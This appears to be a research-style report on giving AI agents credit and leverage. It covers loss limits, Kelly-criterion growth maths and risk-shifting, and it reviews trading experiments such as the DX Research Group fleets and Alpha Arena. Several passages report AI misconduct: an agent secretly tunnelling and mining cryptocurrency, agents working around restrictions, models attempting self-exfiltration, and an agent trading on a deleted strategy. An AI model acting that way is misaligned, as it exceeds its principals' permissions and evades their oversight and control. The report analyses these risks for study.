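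The shared fund also doesn't help a principal with only one agent or no money, and it loosens the limit on each agent. A faulty agent with its own wallet can lose $1,000 in total, but one with a daily allowance can lose $1,000 every day until somebody stops it. Xiang and colleagues prove that the loss from a stolen key is at most the allowance times the number of periods in which the thief could use it, up to the account balance. If the owner takes three days to revoke the key, those three days can span parts of four calendar days, so the thief can take $4,000. Even so, the shared fund reduces the most the company can lose across all its agents from $100,000 to $20,000.

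Unlike a company's shared fund, AgentBank pools money from different owners and invests part of it, so the owners have a claim on the bank instead of cash they control. Such investments can freeze, as they did in one Aave market after an exploit in April 2026. Borrowers were using almost all the dollars in that market for four days, and suppliers of $1.89 billion couldn't withdraw. A company that pools only its own cash avoids this risk.

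The savings may also be too small to matter for agents that buy cheap services. The simulated agents make about 40 payments on an average busy day, with a median of 10 cents. A $50 balance would last such an agent about a week of busy days and cost $2.50 a year in lost interest. Most recorded x402 payments are fictitious or internal to one operator, so Xiang and colleagues had to invent this workload, and nobody has a good estimate of how much money real agents leave idle.

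### Hedges and bans

Suppose an AI agent manages $10,000 of ether for a principal who must pay a large bill in dollars next month. The agent could post $2,000 of margin and sell $10,000 of ether perpetual futures, so that gains on the futures would offset a fall in ether's price. If ether rises 15 percent, the futures lose $1,500 and the ether gains $1,500. The principal is no poorer, but the exchange may liquidate the futures unless the agent adds margin. Liquidation would leave the ether unprotected if its price fell back.

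A ban on all leverage would rule out this hedge, which reduces risk. But the principal's own cash can provide the margin the hedge needs. The agent could also sell the ether, or pay up front for a put option. Borrowing is useful if the principal has little cash and a good reason not to sell, such as the tax a sale would trigger. For most principals, the hedging argument supports a limit on net exposure more than it supports loans.

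Bans are easiest to enforce on banks and brokers, because those are the easiest firms to regulate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that banks have already begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts, while a crypto lending pool accepts any address. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that financial regulation of crypto applies mainly where people exchange it for ordinary money. An agent that holds its own keys and pays other wallets directly may never deal with a regulated firm.

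Even so, a ban would probably displace less borrowing than this argument implies. Pools lend only against collateral worth more than the loan, and the unsecured lenders are tiny. An agent that moved from a margin account to a pool might even pose less risk to its principal, because the pool can take the collateral but nothing more, though the principal would lose a regulated broker's protections and take on the risk of faulty contracts. The argument would be much stronger if large unsecured lenders appeared outside the regulated system.

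### What a prepaid balance guarantees

ClawDeploy (2026), which sells prepaid credits for running AI agents, promises that "Your agent will never spend more than your balance". Customers have to trust the company's software to keep that promise, whereas anyone can check a balance held on a blockchain. A ClawDeploy agent that reaches its individual cap finishes its current conversation before it pauses, so it could go slightly over. Automatic top-ups would also defeat a cap unless they had their own limit.

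Some debt still caps the principal's loss. A $500 credit line that the agent can't raise costs the principal at most $500 plus interest and fees. This is worse than losing $500 of savings, because the principal may not have the money and interest builds up until they repay it. But they can still work out the worst case in advance. For a leveraged position with recourse, the worst case depends on how far the price moves before the lender can sell. The objection is therefore much stronger against margin and futures than against a small purchase card.

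### Does default deter an AI agent?

An employee who misuses a company card may lose their job. Allen and colleagues think that AI agents respond less than humans to financial, legal and reputational concerns, and that designers should set explicit penalties for bad behaviour. They give no measurements to support this view.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that in a simulated society of AI agents, most agents that received a sanction committed another crime, typically within one game hour. However, one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and it treated each report against it as more conflict. Its behavior is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary shopping agent would react to a default notice. The result does support the study's narrower point that deterrence may depend on the goals in an agent's prompt.

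A principal could instruct an agent to protect its credit record, and the agent would probably try. George's post already calls lost trust "worse than losing money" for an agent. But a statement like that is easy to write, and the principal can change the instruction the day before a payment is due. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that a penalized agent could also copy itself under new credentials.

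An agent that doesn't mind defaulting is a serious problem for a lender mainly when the lender can't collect from the agent's principal. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will need ways to hold agents themselves accountable, partly because principals may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. Holding agents accountable would work only if they had stable goals that a penalty could frustrate, and lenders can't count on that today. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring registered capital or insurance behind each agent, which would protect the lender whatever the agent's goals are.

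### Does a wallet or credit line make an agent autonomous?

Floe Labs tells customers that "Financial independence is the precursor to agent autonomy", and *The Agent Economy* argues that agents without financial autonomy still depend on human sponsors. Course material from the blockchain Avalanche argues against even spending limits, because they require human authorisation.

Allen and colleagues consider it an industry misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. They distinguish "intelligence autonomy", the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, from "execution autonomy", which is resistance to tampering and shutdown. Modern agents already have a large degree of intelligence autonomy. A wallet automates payment, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a person, but it adds to neither kind of autonomy. Ordinary bank and card systems can automate payment too.

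*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls an agent self-funding when its expected revenue covers its costs, including computing, tools and transaction fees. Whoever controls the agent's host can still switch it off, however much money it has.

Borrowing doesn't make an agent financially independent. If it earns $90 a day and costs $100 a day to run, a $300 loan keeps it going for 30 days. It then owes $300 plus interest and still loses $10 a day. A loan can cover a temporary shortfall, but it also gives the lender power over the agent. ClawCredit's borrowers must hand over their prompts and transcripts, and t54 can reject any purchase. ATXP's *How Agents Pay for API Calls* ties genuine autonomy to financial independence, but ATXP offers agents a balance that a developer has to load.

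A prepaid wallet automates payments just as well as credit does, so autonomy is no reason to prefer credit. If an agent tries to escape human control, autonomy is a reason to refuse it credit. Allen and colleagues discuss "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down. They cite tests in which models completed many of the steps needed to copy themselves to outside servers, but not the whole sequence. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. Newer models may get further, and borrowed money would pay for more servers.

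### Credit with conditions

Several proposals would allow agents limited credit. The simplest lets an agent borrow only within its principal's own credit limit. *Agentic Commerce*, by the payments company Increase, argues that "the existing rails are best", and its author looks forward to ChatGPT booking a holiday on their credit cards. But a bank sets a card's limit by estimating what a person could repay. A principal with a $10,000 limit may be able to repay $10,000 over two years and still be unwilling to risk more than $300 on an agent's mistakes. A separate, lower limit for the agent solves this, but the principal has to remember to set one.

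George would let agents borrow only for a named purpose, as with t54's *Claw Credit*, and repay from the proceeds. This restricts what the agent can buy, but the purchase may still not earn enough to repay the loan. An agent could spend $500 on the data it named, produce a report that nobody wants, and have nothing to repay with. If it borrowed for computing instead, the lender couldn't resell what the agent had already used.

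Requiring collateral protects lenders much better but, as George objects, it excludes the agents with the strongest case for credit. To get one of Floe's dollar loans, for example, an agent must already have $10,000 to borrow $9,500. Gatta and colleagues also suggest, as a question for future work, that tying up a large deposit might cost an agent more than the profit from honest work. An agent that locks up $10,000 for a year to earn $400 would make more by keeping the money in an account paying 5 percent. The agents still willing to post the deposit might then be those that expect to gain by cheating.

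The strictest proposal requires a person to approve each new debt. Many consumers seem to want at least this much control. PYMNTS's *Giving AI Credit*, a survey report from October 2026, found that people are open to an agent's help with credit, but fewer would let it submit an application even with their approval. Catena's *Beyond Automation*, from another company that sells financial accounts for agents, warns that work will "jam up waiting for human authorization". The delay matters, but inattention is probably the bigger problem. If an agent makes 200 small purchases on credit a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, the principal spends 100 minutes a day on approvals and will soon stop reading the requests. Approval works better for a few large loans. Even then, it covers only new borrowing, so it would not have stopped the margin account's leverage from rising from 2× to 3× when the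 price fell.

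## How does leverage enlarge the harm from a mistaken or misaligned agent?

Leverage multiplies the losses from an AI agent's forecasting errors. It can also make a bad gamble attractive, because someone else bears part of the loss. If the agent has the wrong goal, credit gives it more money to pursue that goal. The arguments for these effects are mostly mathematical. Experiments on AI models have tested parts of them, usually without any borrowing.

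### Overestimating a return

Suppose an asset has an average yearly return of μ and a volatility of σ, which is the standard deviation of that return. An agent keeps its leverage at L by adjusting its position as the price moves. If we ignore interest, the account's long-run growth rate is approximately:

**Lμ − L²σ²/2**

Leverage multiplies the average return, but the amount by which volatility reduces compound growth rises with the square of leverage. If an asset gains 20 percent and then loses 20 percent, an unlevered account ends 4 percent down, a 2× account ends 16 percent down, and a 5× account doubles and then loses everything.

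Growth is highest when L = μ/σ². The mathematician and investor Edward Thorp derives both expressions in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006). The Kelly criterion is a rule for sizing repeated bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run.

The table assumes a true return of 5 percent and a volatility of 20 percent. Growth rates are logarithmic, so a rate of −25 percent means the typical (median) account shrinks by about 22 percent a year.

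| Leverage | Log growth per year | Typical value of $10,000 after three years | Average value after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | +3% | $10,942 | $11,618 |
| 1.25× | +3.1% | $10,983 | $12,062 |
| 2.5× | 0% | $10,000 | $14,550 |
| 5× | −25% | $4,724 | $21,170 |

An agent that knows the true return chooses 1.25× leverage and gains almost nothing over an account with no debt. An agent that believes the return is 20 percent chooses 5×. It expects log growth of 50 percent a year and gets −25 percent. If it couldn't borrow, the same false belief would do little harm, because it could at most put the whole account into an asset that grows at 3 percent.

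An agent loses more growth by overestimating the return than by underestimating it by the same factor. Thorp shows that an account at c times the growth-maximizing leverage grows at c(2 − c) times the maximum rate. An agent aiming for that leverage therefore gets three quarters of the maximum growth rate if it estimates the return at half its true value, and no growth if it estimates the return at double. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, warn that this approach, the Kelly strategy, is dangerous for investors whose estimates are wrong, especially those of average returns.

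An agent can easily make large errors when estimating returns. If an asset has 20 percent volatility, an estimate of its average return from one year of data has a standard error of 20 percentage points. An agent relying on that one year would estimate a return of 20 percent or more about 23 percent of the time through luck alone. Thorp adds that forecasts of unusually high stock returns are more likely to be too high than too low. Searching thousands of assets for the best forecast probably makes this worse, since the agent will tend to pick assets whose returns it has overestimated.

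Misjudging volatility is just as harmful. If the agent estimates the return correctly but puts volatility at 10 percent, it again chooses 5×. Keeping leverage fixed doesn't solve this, because the risk of a given leverage rises with market volatility. In the two live trading systems described in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), a slider kept leverage fixed while volatility varied 5.7-fold.

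The formula also makes borrowing look better than it is because it leaves out interest. In the table's example, any interest rate above 1 percent would make borrowing reduce growth. The formula assumes smooth price changes too, but *Levy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals* (2025) notes that expected log growth becomes minus infinity if a single price move could wipe out the account.

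Thorp's remedy is to use less leverage than the estimates suggest. Halving 5× to 2.5× would raise growth in the example from −25 percent to zero. According to *Optimal Diversification and Leverage in a Utility-Based Portfolio Allocation Approach* (2025), uncertainty about the return lowers the best leverage, and lowers it more the longer the account has to survive.

In options trading, one omitted order can do as much harm as a bad forecast. Suppose an agent sells a put option that obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each, buys a second put at $95 as protection, and collects $1 a share overall. It can lose at most $400. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) compares this with the same position without the protective put, which can lose $9,900. Wang and Saxena examined 26 systems that let AI models trade options or recommend trades. Seventeen could trade without a mandatory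 human step, and 13 could reach unlimited losses. These figures don't measure how often agents make such mistakes.

### When the agent maximises the average

An agent that maximises expected money can harm its principal even if its estimates are correct. In the table, the average value rises with leverage even as the typical account shrinks, because a few accounts make enormous gains. Such an agent would choose 5× over 1×, and 10× over 5×. It would borrow as much as it could whenever the expected return exceeded the interest rate.

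*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models hypothetical choices between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. Recent models were generally closer to maximising expected value than older ones, though Claude Opus 5.5 was very cautious and often refused to choose. The leading models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average, GPT-5.6 Sol would accept a sure amount about 8 percent lower, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 15 percent lower, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24 percent lower.

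An agent that followed the Kelly criterion, which maximises long-run growth, and had its whole account at stake would accept about 13 percent less. Several models were therefore roughly as cautious as that agent at very high stakes, but much less cautious at the stakes of an ordinary retail account. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10.

Mikaelson and colleagues asked models about lotteries, not borrowing, and they caution that these answers may not predict what agents do in practice. The claim that a risk-neutral model would choose the maximum leverage is an inference from its answers.

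### Gambling with the lender's money

Suppose the agent's estimates are correct but its incentives are wrong. An account holds $50 of assets, funded by $40 of debt and $10 of equity. The agent can take a fair gamble that raises or lowers the value of the assets by 40 percent.

| | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $70 | $30 | $50 |
| Lender receives, without recourse | $40 | $30 | $35 |
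| Borrower's equity, without recourse | $30 | $0 | $15 |
| Borrower's equity, with full recourse | $30 | −$10 | $10 |

Without recourse, the gamble raises the borrower's expected equity from $10 to $15, and the lender loses $5 on average. The borrower can expect to profit even from a gamble that loses money on average. With a 40 percent chance of success, the assets would fall to $46 on average, but the borrower's expected equity would rise to $12.

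Economists use the term risk-shifting for borrowers taking more risk because their lenders would bear much of the loss. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, compare it to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own. In their example, an owner can promise lenders a low-risk project, borrow the money and then choose a riskier project with the same expected payoff. The owner's equity works like a call option on the firm, so it gains value as the outcome becomes less certain.

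Lenders can anticipate this and charge more. In the example, a lender who expected the gamble would demand $50 back instead of $40, because an even chance of receiving $50 or $30 is worth $40. The higher price protects the lender, but it also removes the borrower's reason to be careful, because a borrower who played safe would have $50 of assets and owe all $50.

An AI agent could serve its principal perfectly and still harm a lender, when the principal gains at the lender's expense. Blockchain lending pools reduce this risk by requiring collateral and liquidating it early.

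### Gambling to recover losses

The incentive to gamble grows as equity shrinks. If the account above falls to $41 of assets and $1 of equity, the same 40 percent gamble raises expected equity from $1 to $8.70. Closing the position would save only that $1, so the borrower has little reason to do it.

*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) shows that an agent near ruin can gamble without any taste for risk. The agent in the model repeatedly chooses between a safe and a risky action to maximise its total reward, and the process ends if it reaches ruin. In one version, the safe action loses 16 points each time. The risky one has a 40 percent chance of gaining 30 points and otherwise loses 50, which is slightly worse on average. The agent still gambles when it has 16 points or fewer, even though ruin carries a penalty of 100,000 points,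 because the safe action would ruin it immediately and the gamble might delay ruin.

When both actions make money on average, the result reverses, and the agent avoids risk near ruin to preserve its chance of future gains. A trading agent is therefore most dangerous when it has little equity left and no profitable trades, for instance because interest is using up its equity. But unlike Chen's agent, which can't stop playing, a trading agent could close its positions and repay its loans.

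Some language models keep betting when they should stop. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six smaller or older models on a slot machine that cost players an average of 10 percent of each bet. The models started with $100 and could stop at any time. When every bet was $10, each model went bankrupt in at most 3.1 percent of its games. When the models could bet between $5 and $100, they went bankrupt in 5 to 72 percent of games, depending on the model.

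Larger bets explain only part of this. Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5 percent of games when it had to choose one stake of up to $70 and keep it, but in 85 percent when it could choose a new stake each round under the same cap. In a similar comparison, the model placed no bet in 44 of 100 games with a fixed stake, so some of the gap reflects whether it started playing. In a second game, asking the six models to set their own profit goals roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19 to 36 percent, and the models often raised their goals during play.

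A margin account, like these games, lets an agent choose a new stake after each loss. The models couldn't borrow, so their games ended when they went bankrupt. A credit line would have let them continue, though newer models may be better at stopping.

### A reward that ignores the debt

Full recourse makes the principal owe any shortfall, which should remove the incentive to gamble only if the agent takes that debt into account. Suppose a developer trains a trading agent with a reward equal to its profit and ends each training run when the account reaches zero. A run that empties the account then earns the same reward as one that leaves the principal $10,000 in debt, so the agent can learn to gamble as if there were no recourse.

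In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent in this position can become risk-seeking when it has little money and little time left. In one of their examples, an agent starts with $1 and plays a game of three rounds. In each round, it can take a guaranteed $1 or toss a coin to win or lose $10. The game ends early if the agent runs out of money.

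If the agent can't lose more than it has, tossing the coin first gives it an expected $6.88, compared with $6.50 for taking the dollar first. But if the principal has to pay the remaining losses, the agent's best strategy leaves the principal with an expected $1.25, compared with $4 if the agent took the dollar every time. With ten rounds, the agent has more future income to protect, so taking the dollar is better for both.

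A larger penalty for losing doesn't help if the agent's score can't fall below zero. An agent with $1 treats a $10 loss and a $1,000 loss the same. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding safer outcomes instead, which works only when a safe action and a dangerous one lead to different outcomes. If the developer controls the scoring, a simpler fix is to count the debt. In the coin game, an agent whose score included every dollar its principal owed would take the safe dollar.

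Jarne Ornia and colleagues also described the coin game to five language models and told them to maximise expected returns. With three rounds and plenty of time to reason, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 tossed the coin. With ten rounds, or with instructions to reason less, they took the dollar. The two models without extended reasoning always took the dollar. This was an informal test with no principal to repay the losses, so it shows that models can work out the incentive when asked, but not that training on profit has produced trading agents that act on it.

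### Credit as extra resources

An agent with a wrong goal can do more damage if it has more money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* argues that money is useful for almost any goal, so a misaligned agent may seek it even if nobody asked it to. The paper cites an agent that opened hidden network tunnels and mined cryptocurrency without instructions while Alibaba researchers were developing it. That agent used computing power it could already reach, so we can only infer whether a similar agent would borrow.

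Whether credit increases an agent's spending power depends on the kind of credit. A collateralised loan gives an agent less to spend than selling the collateral would. A card with a $10,000 limit lets an agent with a $1,000 prepaid balance spend $11,000. Credit delegation also increases spending power, because the agent can borrow against collateral it couldn't sell.

An instruction not to borrow is a weak limit if it appears only in the agent's prompt, because Anthropic and OpenAI both reported incidents in 2026 in which their agents worked around restrictions. An agent's assurances don't add much protection. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) found that feedback with no real content could make trading agents sound more aware of risk, and concluded that talking about a constraint is different from reasoning with it.

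The prediction-market trading system described in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) keeps its limits in separate code that checks every order. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, also recommends independent limits and lists positions that are too large among the main problems. Wang and Saxena found such limits in only 10 of the 22 options systems that could place orders.

### Less time to correct a mistake

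Leverage reduces the time a principal has to notice a problem. Typical price movements grow with the square root of time, so an account at leverage L reaches a given percentage loss about L² times sooner. With annual volatility of 20 percent, an unlevered account typically gains or loses 20 percent over a year. A 5× account typically moves that much in about two weeks, and a 10× account in less than four days. A monthly review might be enough for the unlevered account, but the 10× account could lose all its money before the first review.

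Because agents act quickly, credit can also let a faulty agent spend much more before its principal steps in. Suppose the agent spends $500 a minute and the principal notices after half an hour. If the agent has only a $1,000 prepaid balance, it stops after two minutes. With another $20,000 of credit, it spends $15,000 before the principal notices. The agent could in principle catch the mistake sooner than a person would, but when it checks its work it may repeat the reasoning that caused the mistake.

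Once the principal notices the problem, how much they can recover depends on the payment system. If a card issuer reverses a disputed purchase, it also cancels the debt. On a blockchain, if the agent sends borrowed tokens to the wrong address, the debt remains on the principal's account. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. The paper doesn't mention any borrowing in that case, but if the tokens had been borrowed, the same error would also have left a debt.

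Blockchain payments can sometimes be recovered. The paper acknowledges that some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, that exchanges can intervene when someone converts tokens into ordinary money, and that Ethereum has reversed transactions at least once. But a freeze helps only if the issuer acts before the recipient exchanges the stablecoins for another token, and the principal's loan keeps accruing interest in the meantime.

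## What have AI agents done when given leverage?

In the largest published record of AI agents trading with leverage, the agents lost money, and the leverage they used depended mostly on their users' settings. The DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds and runs trading agents, published the record in September 2026 in the paper *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. The paper covers two fleets of agents, only one of which could use leverage.

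| | Vaults | Futures agents |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 26 February to 18 March 2026 | 8 June to 15 August 2026 |
| Number of agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599 in total, about 100 active at once |
| Money | Real ether | Mostly paper accounts of $10,000 |
| Assets | 12 tokens on the Base blockchain | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Leverage | None | Median of 5× per position |
| Model | Qwen3-235B | Mostly Qwen3.7-plus |

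### Herding among agents that couldn't borrow

The vault agents traded memecoins, which are tokens whose price depends almost entirely on their popularity. About every five minutes, each agent chose to buy, sell or wait. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour, at a peak of 441 purchases a minute. The DX Research Group also counted 3,878 episodes in which at least ten vaults sold within ten minutes. During a sell-off of another token, vaults made 438 sales with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between them. The average overlap between two vaults' holdings rose from 30 to 47 percent over the three weeks.

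Every vault used the same model and chose from the same 12 tokens, so some agreement was inevitable. People who trade memecoins also herd, and the study had no human group to compare with the vaults. Ninety-three percent of trades fell in five-minute windows that contained both buying and selling, so the agents didn't all move in one direction.

The median vault finished with 49 percent of its starting value, and 16 percent of vaults made a profit. Fees alone could have caused a loss that large. The platform charged 2.3 percent per trade, so a vault that bought and sold with its whole balance fifteen times would have lost half of it even if prices had not changed. In total, users withdrew 92 percent of the ether they had deposited, so the larger vaults probably did much better than the median one. With 2× leverage, a 51 percent fall in the value of the tokens would have wiped out an account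 and left a small debt.

### The same leverage in calm and volatile markets

Most futures agents traded with simulated money at live prices from Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. Six users also let agents trade with real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000. The DX Research Group split the 6,400 positions that agents had closed by 24 July into six equal groups, based on how much the asset's price had moved in the day before the trade.

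| Volatility per hour | Median leverage | Median position | Ended in liquidation | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5× | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 0.49% | 5× | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 0.70% | 5× | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 0.94% | 5× | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 1.22% | 5× | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 1.75% | 5× | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

At 5× leverage, a typical day's price movement changes the margin behind a position by about 8 percent in the calmest group and 43 percent in the most volatile one. These agents kept their leverage the same as volatility rose, and tended to take larger positions in the more volatile assets. To keep their risk constant, they would have had to cut their leverage, as the growth formula also implies.

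The 5× figure describes each position, and the leverage of the whole account was much lower. The agents used isolated margin, under which a liquidation takes only the money set aside for that position. In a $10,000 account, a $5,000 position at 5× needs $1,000 of margin. It creates exposure of half the equity, and its liquidation costs about a tenth of the account. The DX Research Group puts median exposure for whole accounts at about 0.1× equity, which is still more than four times the figure for a sample of human traders on the same exchange.

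Users' settings explain much of the leverage agents used. Each step up on a five-step risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4×. When a user named a leverage in the written strategy, the agent's leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Differences between individual agents accounted for 60 percent of the variation in leverage. The study therefore doesn't show what leverage a model would pick without user settings, but it does show that agents rarely corrected a setting that was too high for the market.

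### Where the liquidations came from

Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74 percent of gross losses (the total lost on losing trades, before subtracting gains). Agents that followed a momentum strategy, buying what had been rising, with the trading-frequency slider at its maximum held about 11 percent of the positions but had 128 of the liquidations. About 18 percent of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4 percent of all the others. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had 411 positions and no liquidations.

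Fast momentum trading may not have caused the liquidations. Users chose these settings themselves, and someone who picks the fastest setting may also want more risk in other ways. Only 70 agents held positions in that configuration, and some may have had the same owner. A few bad days don't explain the association, since it held when agents were compared within each day, but establishing the cause would require an experiment that assigned the settings at random.

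The DX Research Group also calculated what would have happened if every position had closed automatically at a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain. The average result would have improved by 0.39 percentage points, with about 60 percent of the improvement coming from avoiding liquidations. Much of the rest would have come from keeping gains. Of the positions that were up at least 3 percent at some point in the first day, almost half closed at a loss. Even so, none of the 16 exit rules in the analysis would have made the fleet profitable. The rules also depend on the platform working. In one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without their automatic exit.

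The simulated accounts probably made leverage look safer than it is. They charged no funding fees and assumed every trade went through at the current price. In a real crash, an order to sell at a 2 percent loss may go through only at a much larger loss. The simulation also required a maintenance margin of just 0.4 percent, so a 5× bet on a rising price could survive a fall of almost 20 percent. According to the study, Hyperliquid's real rules would have triggered liquidation about twice as early.

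The authors run the platform, and their conclusion that builders should improve the software around the model suits their company, which builds such software. But they also report that their own agents lose money, and they list three earlier findings they had to retract.

### Instructions that changed the risk and instructions that didn't

One set of prompts required the futures agents to calculate and state how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents did this in 45 percent of the turns in which they opened a position, but still took positions of the same size. Agents that stated the distance had a liquidation rate of 5.8 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for agents that didn't. The DX Research Group interprets stating the distance as a sign of aggressive intent.

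That is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned agents to state the distance. Fast momentum agents may have done the calculation more often than cautious ones, which would produce the same gap even if the calculation had no connection to intent. The result gives no reason to think the arithmetic makes agents more reckless, but it does count against relying on the instruction as a safeguard, because agents skipped it more than half the time and didn't reduce their positions when they followed it.

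Agents respond better to a specific number. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested rules for agents that traded stocks in historical markets. A rule to hold 30 percent cash when the market looked risky reduced the share of money in stocks by about 30 percentage points. It also reduced the maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, by about 9 points and the return by 5.6 points. The cash rule alone had about the same effect as four risk rules together. Such rules helped in the falling market of 2022 and hurt in the rebound of 2020, and none of them improved the agents' choice of stocks.

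Users' written instructions may still fail to limit what an agent does. In the futures fleet, a user's strategy text often overrode their trading-frequency slider, so agents traded far more often than the slider allowed. In the vaults, the slider usually took precedence. One futures agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and it was still citing the deleted text three weeks later. An agent with this fault might keep trading at 10× leverage after its user withdrew permission.

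The platform showed the futures agents a list of the top three assets by gains, by losses and by trading volume. An asset that just made the list attracted 1.75 times as many trades as an otherwise similar asset that just missed it. This is the study's clearest causal result, and it means that a software designer's choice of what to show can lead many agents to take the same leveraged position.

### Differences between models and luck

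A better model might not have improved the futures fleet's results. The DX Research Group replayed 416 situations from its platform with three models, Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7. All three fell short of the best achievable result by about 2.6 percent, with no measurable difference between them. When the models had to make a trade and were given each situation repeatedly, Claude changed its choice of asset or direction in 35 percent of cases and the Qwen models in at least 90 percent. The changed choices did neither better nor worse. The replay tested only which trade the models chose, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model would handle leverage more carefully.

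Luck accounted for large differences in results. Agents with identical prompts ended up about $3,500 apart. In one comparison, the same strategy lost $88 on one schedule and made $21 on another set 15 minutes apart from it.

Other tests do find differences between models. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live test of agents on stocks and crypto, the InvestorAgent program gained 3.79 percent on one biotech stock with GPT-4.1 and lost 6.89 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The study presents such results as evidence that some programs suit some models, but a gap of that size on a single stock could easily be chance. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* recommends running every model several times and ranking two models only when the gap exceeds the spread between runs.

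The futures agents also did worse than the human traders in the comparison sample. Over four days in August, 41 percent of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50 percent of the humans'. Of the agents active that week, 15 percent were in profit, compared with 53 percent of the human accounts. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may overrepresent successful traders. Fees explain only part of the fleet's losses, which were $217,000 by 26 July and would have been $148,000 without fees.

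### Ten models trading currencies

*Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong's business school, reports on ten models that traded currencies, precious metals and a stock index for six weeks from April 2026. Each started with $100,000 and had the same tools, market data and leverage settings. The researchers gave the models no strategy. No users were involved, so users' settings could not explain the differences between the models.

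The models took very different amounts of risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 used relatively high leverage and had larger drawdowns, while GPT-5.4 kept its exposure low and finished near break-even. DeepSeek lost the most, 15.1 percent, and Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9 percent. Kimi K2.5 managed its risk more carefully than most and was among the leaders. The headline results put Qwen first, although one passage says Kimi had the strongest return. HKU Business School concludes that taking more risk did not necessarily lead to better returns.

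We can't conclude from this that high leverage caused DeepSeek's loss or that Qwen is the better trader. Suppose ten accounts had no skill, traded independently and each held 3× exposure to a currency pair with 8 percent annual volatility. After six weeks, the gap between the best and worst account would average about 25 percentage points, the same as the real gap.

The test is better evidence of each model's habits, which show up over hundreds of trades. Grok 4.1 Fast made only about 200 trades, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 each made more than 1,000. DeepSeek and Claude both lost substantial amounts. Frequent trading is expensive when positions are large, because trading costs rise with the size of the position rather than the trader's own stake.

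### Alpha Arena

Six models, all since replaced by newer ones, traded real money with much higher leverage. The research company Nof1 gave each of them $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies from 18 October to 3 November 2025. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, written before the trading ended, each model received prices, trading data and its account balance every two to three minutes, but no news. It then chose whether to trade, how much and at what leverage. The stated goal was to maximise profit.

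Nof1's founder announced the winner, but press accounts differ on the losers' balances. The first column below shows balances calculated from the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025) credits its figures to the founder.

| Model | Final balance, Protos | Final balance, ForkLog |
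|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

The Protos figures are more likely to be right. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, citing the organisers, puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62 percent, which matches Protos but not ForkLog. ForkLog itself notes that the contest's website showed worse results than those in its article. By either set of figures, the six accounts together lost 28 to 30 percent in 17 days.

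On 19 October, for example, Claude had $10,259 in its account and bought about $67,000 of bitcoin futures at a leverage setting of 20×. Including a position it already held in another token, its total exposure was 7.7 times its equity. It set an automatic exit 1.5 percent below the purchase price, which would have cost it about a tenth of the account. Bitcoin rose 2.8 percent, and the position closed at its profit target less than 16 hours later with a gain of roughly $1,840. Claude reviewed the trade 443 times before it closed and kept to its plan. Despite the gain on this trade, it finished the contest with a large loss.

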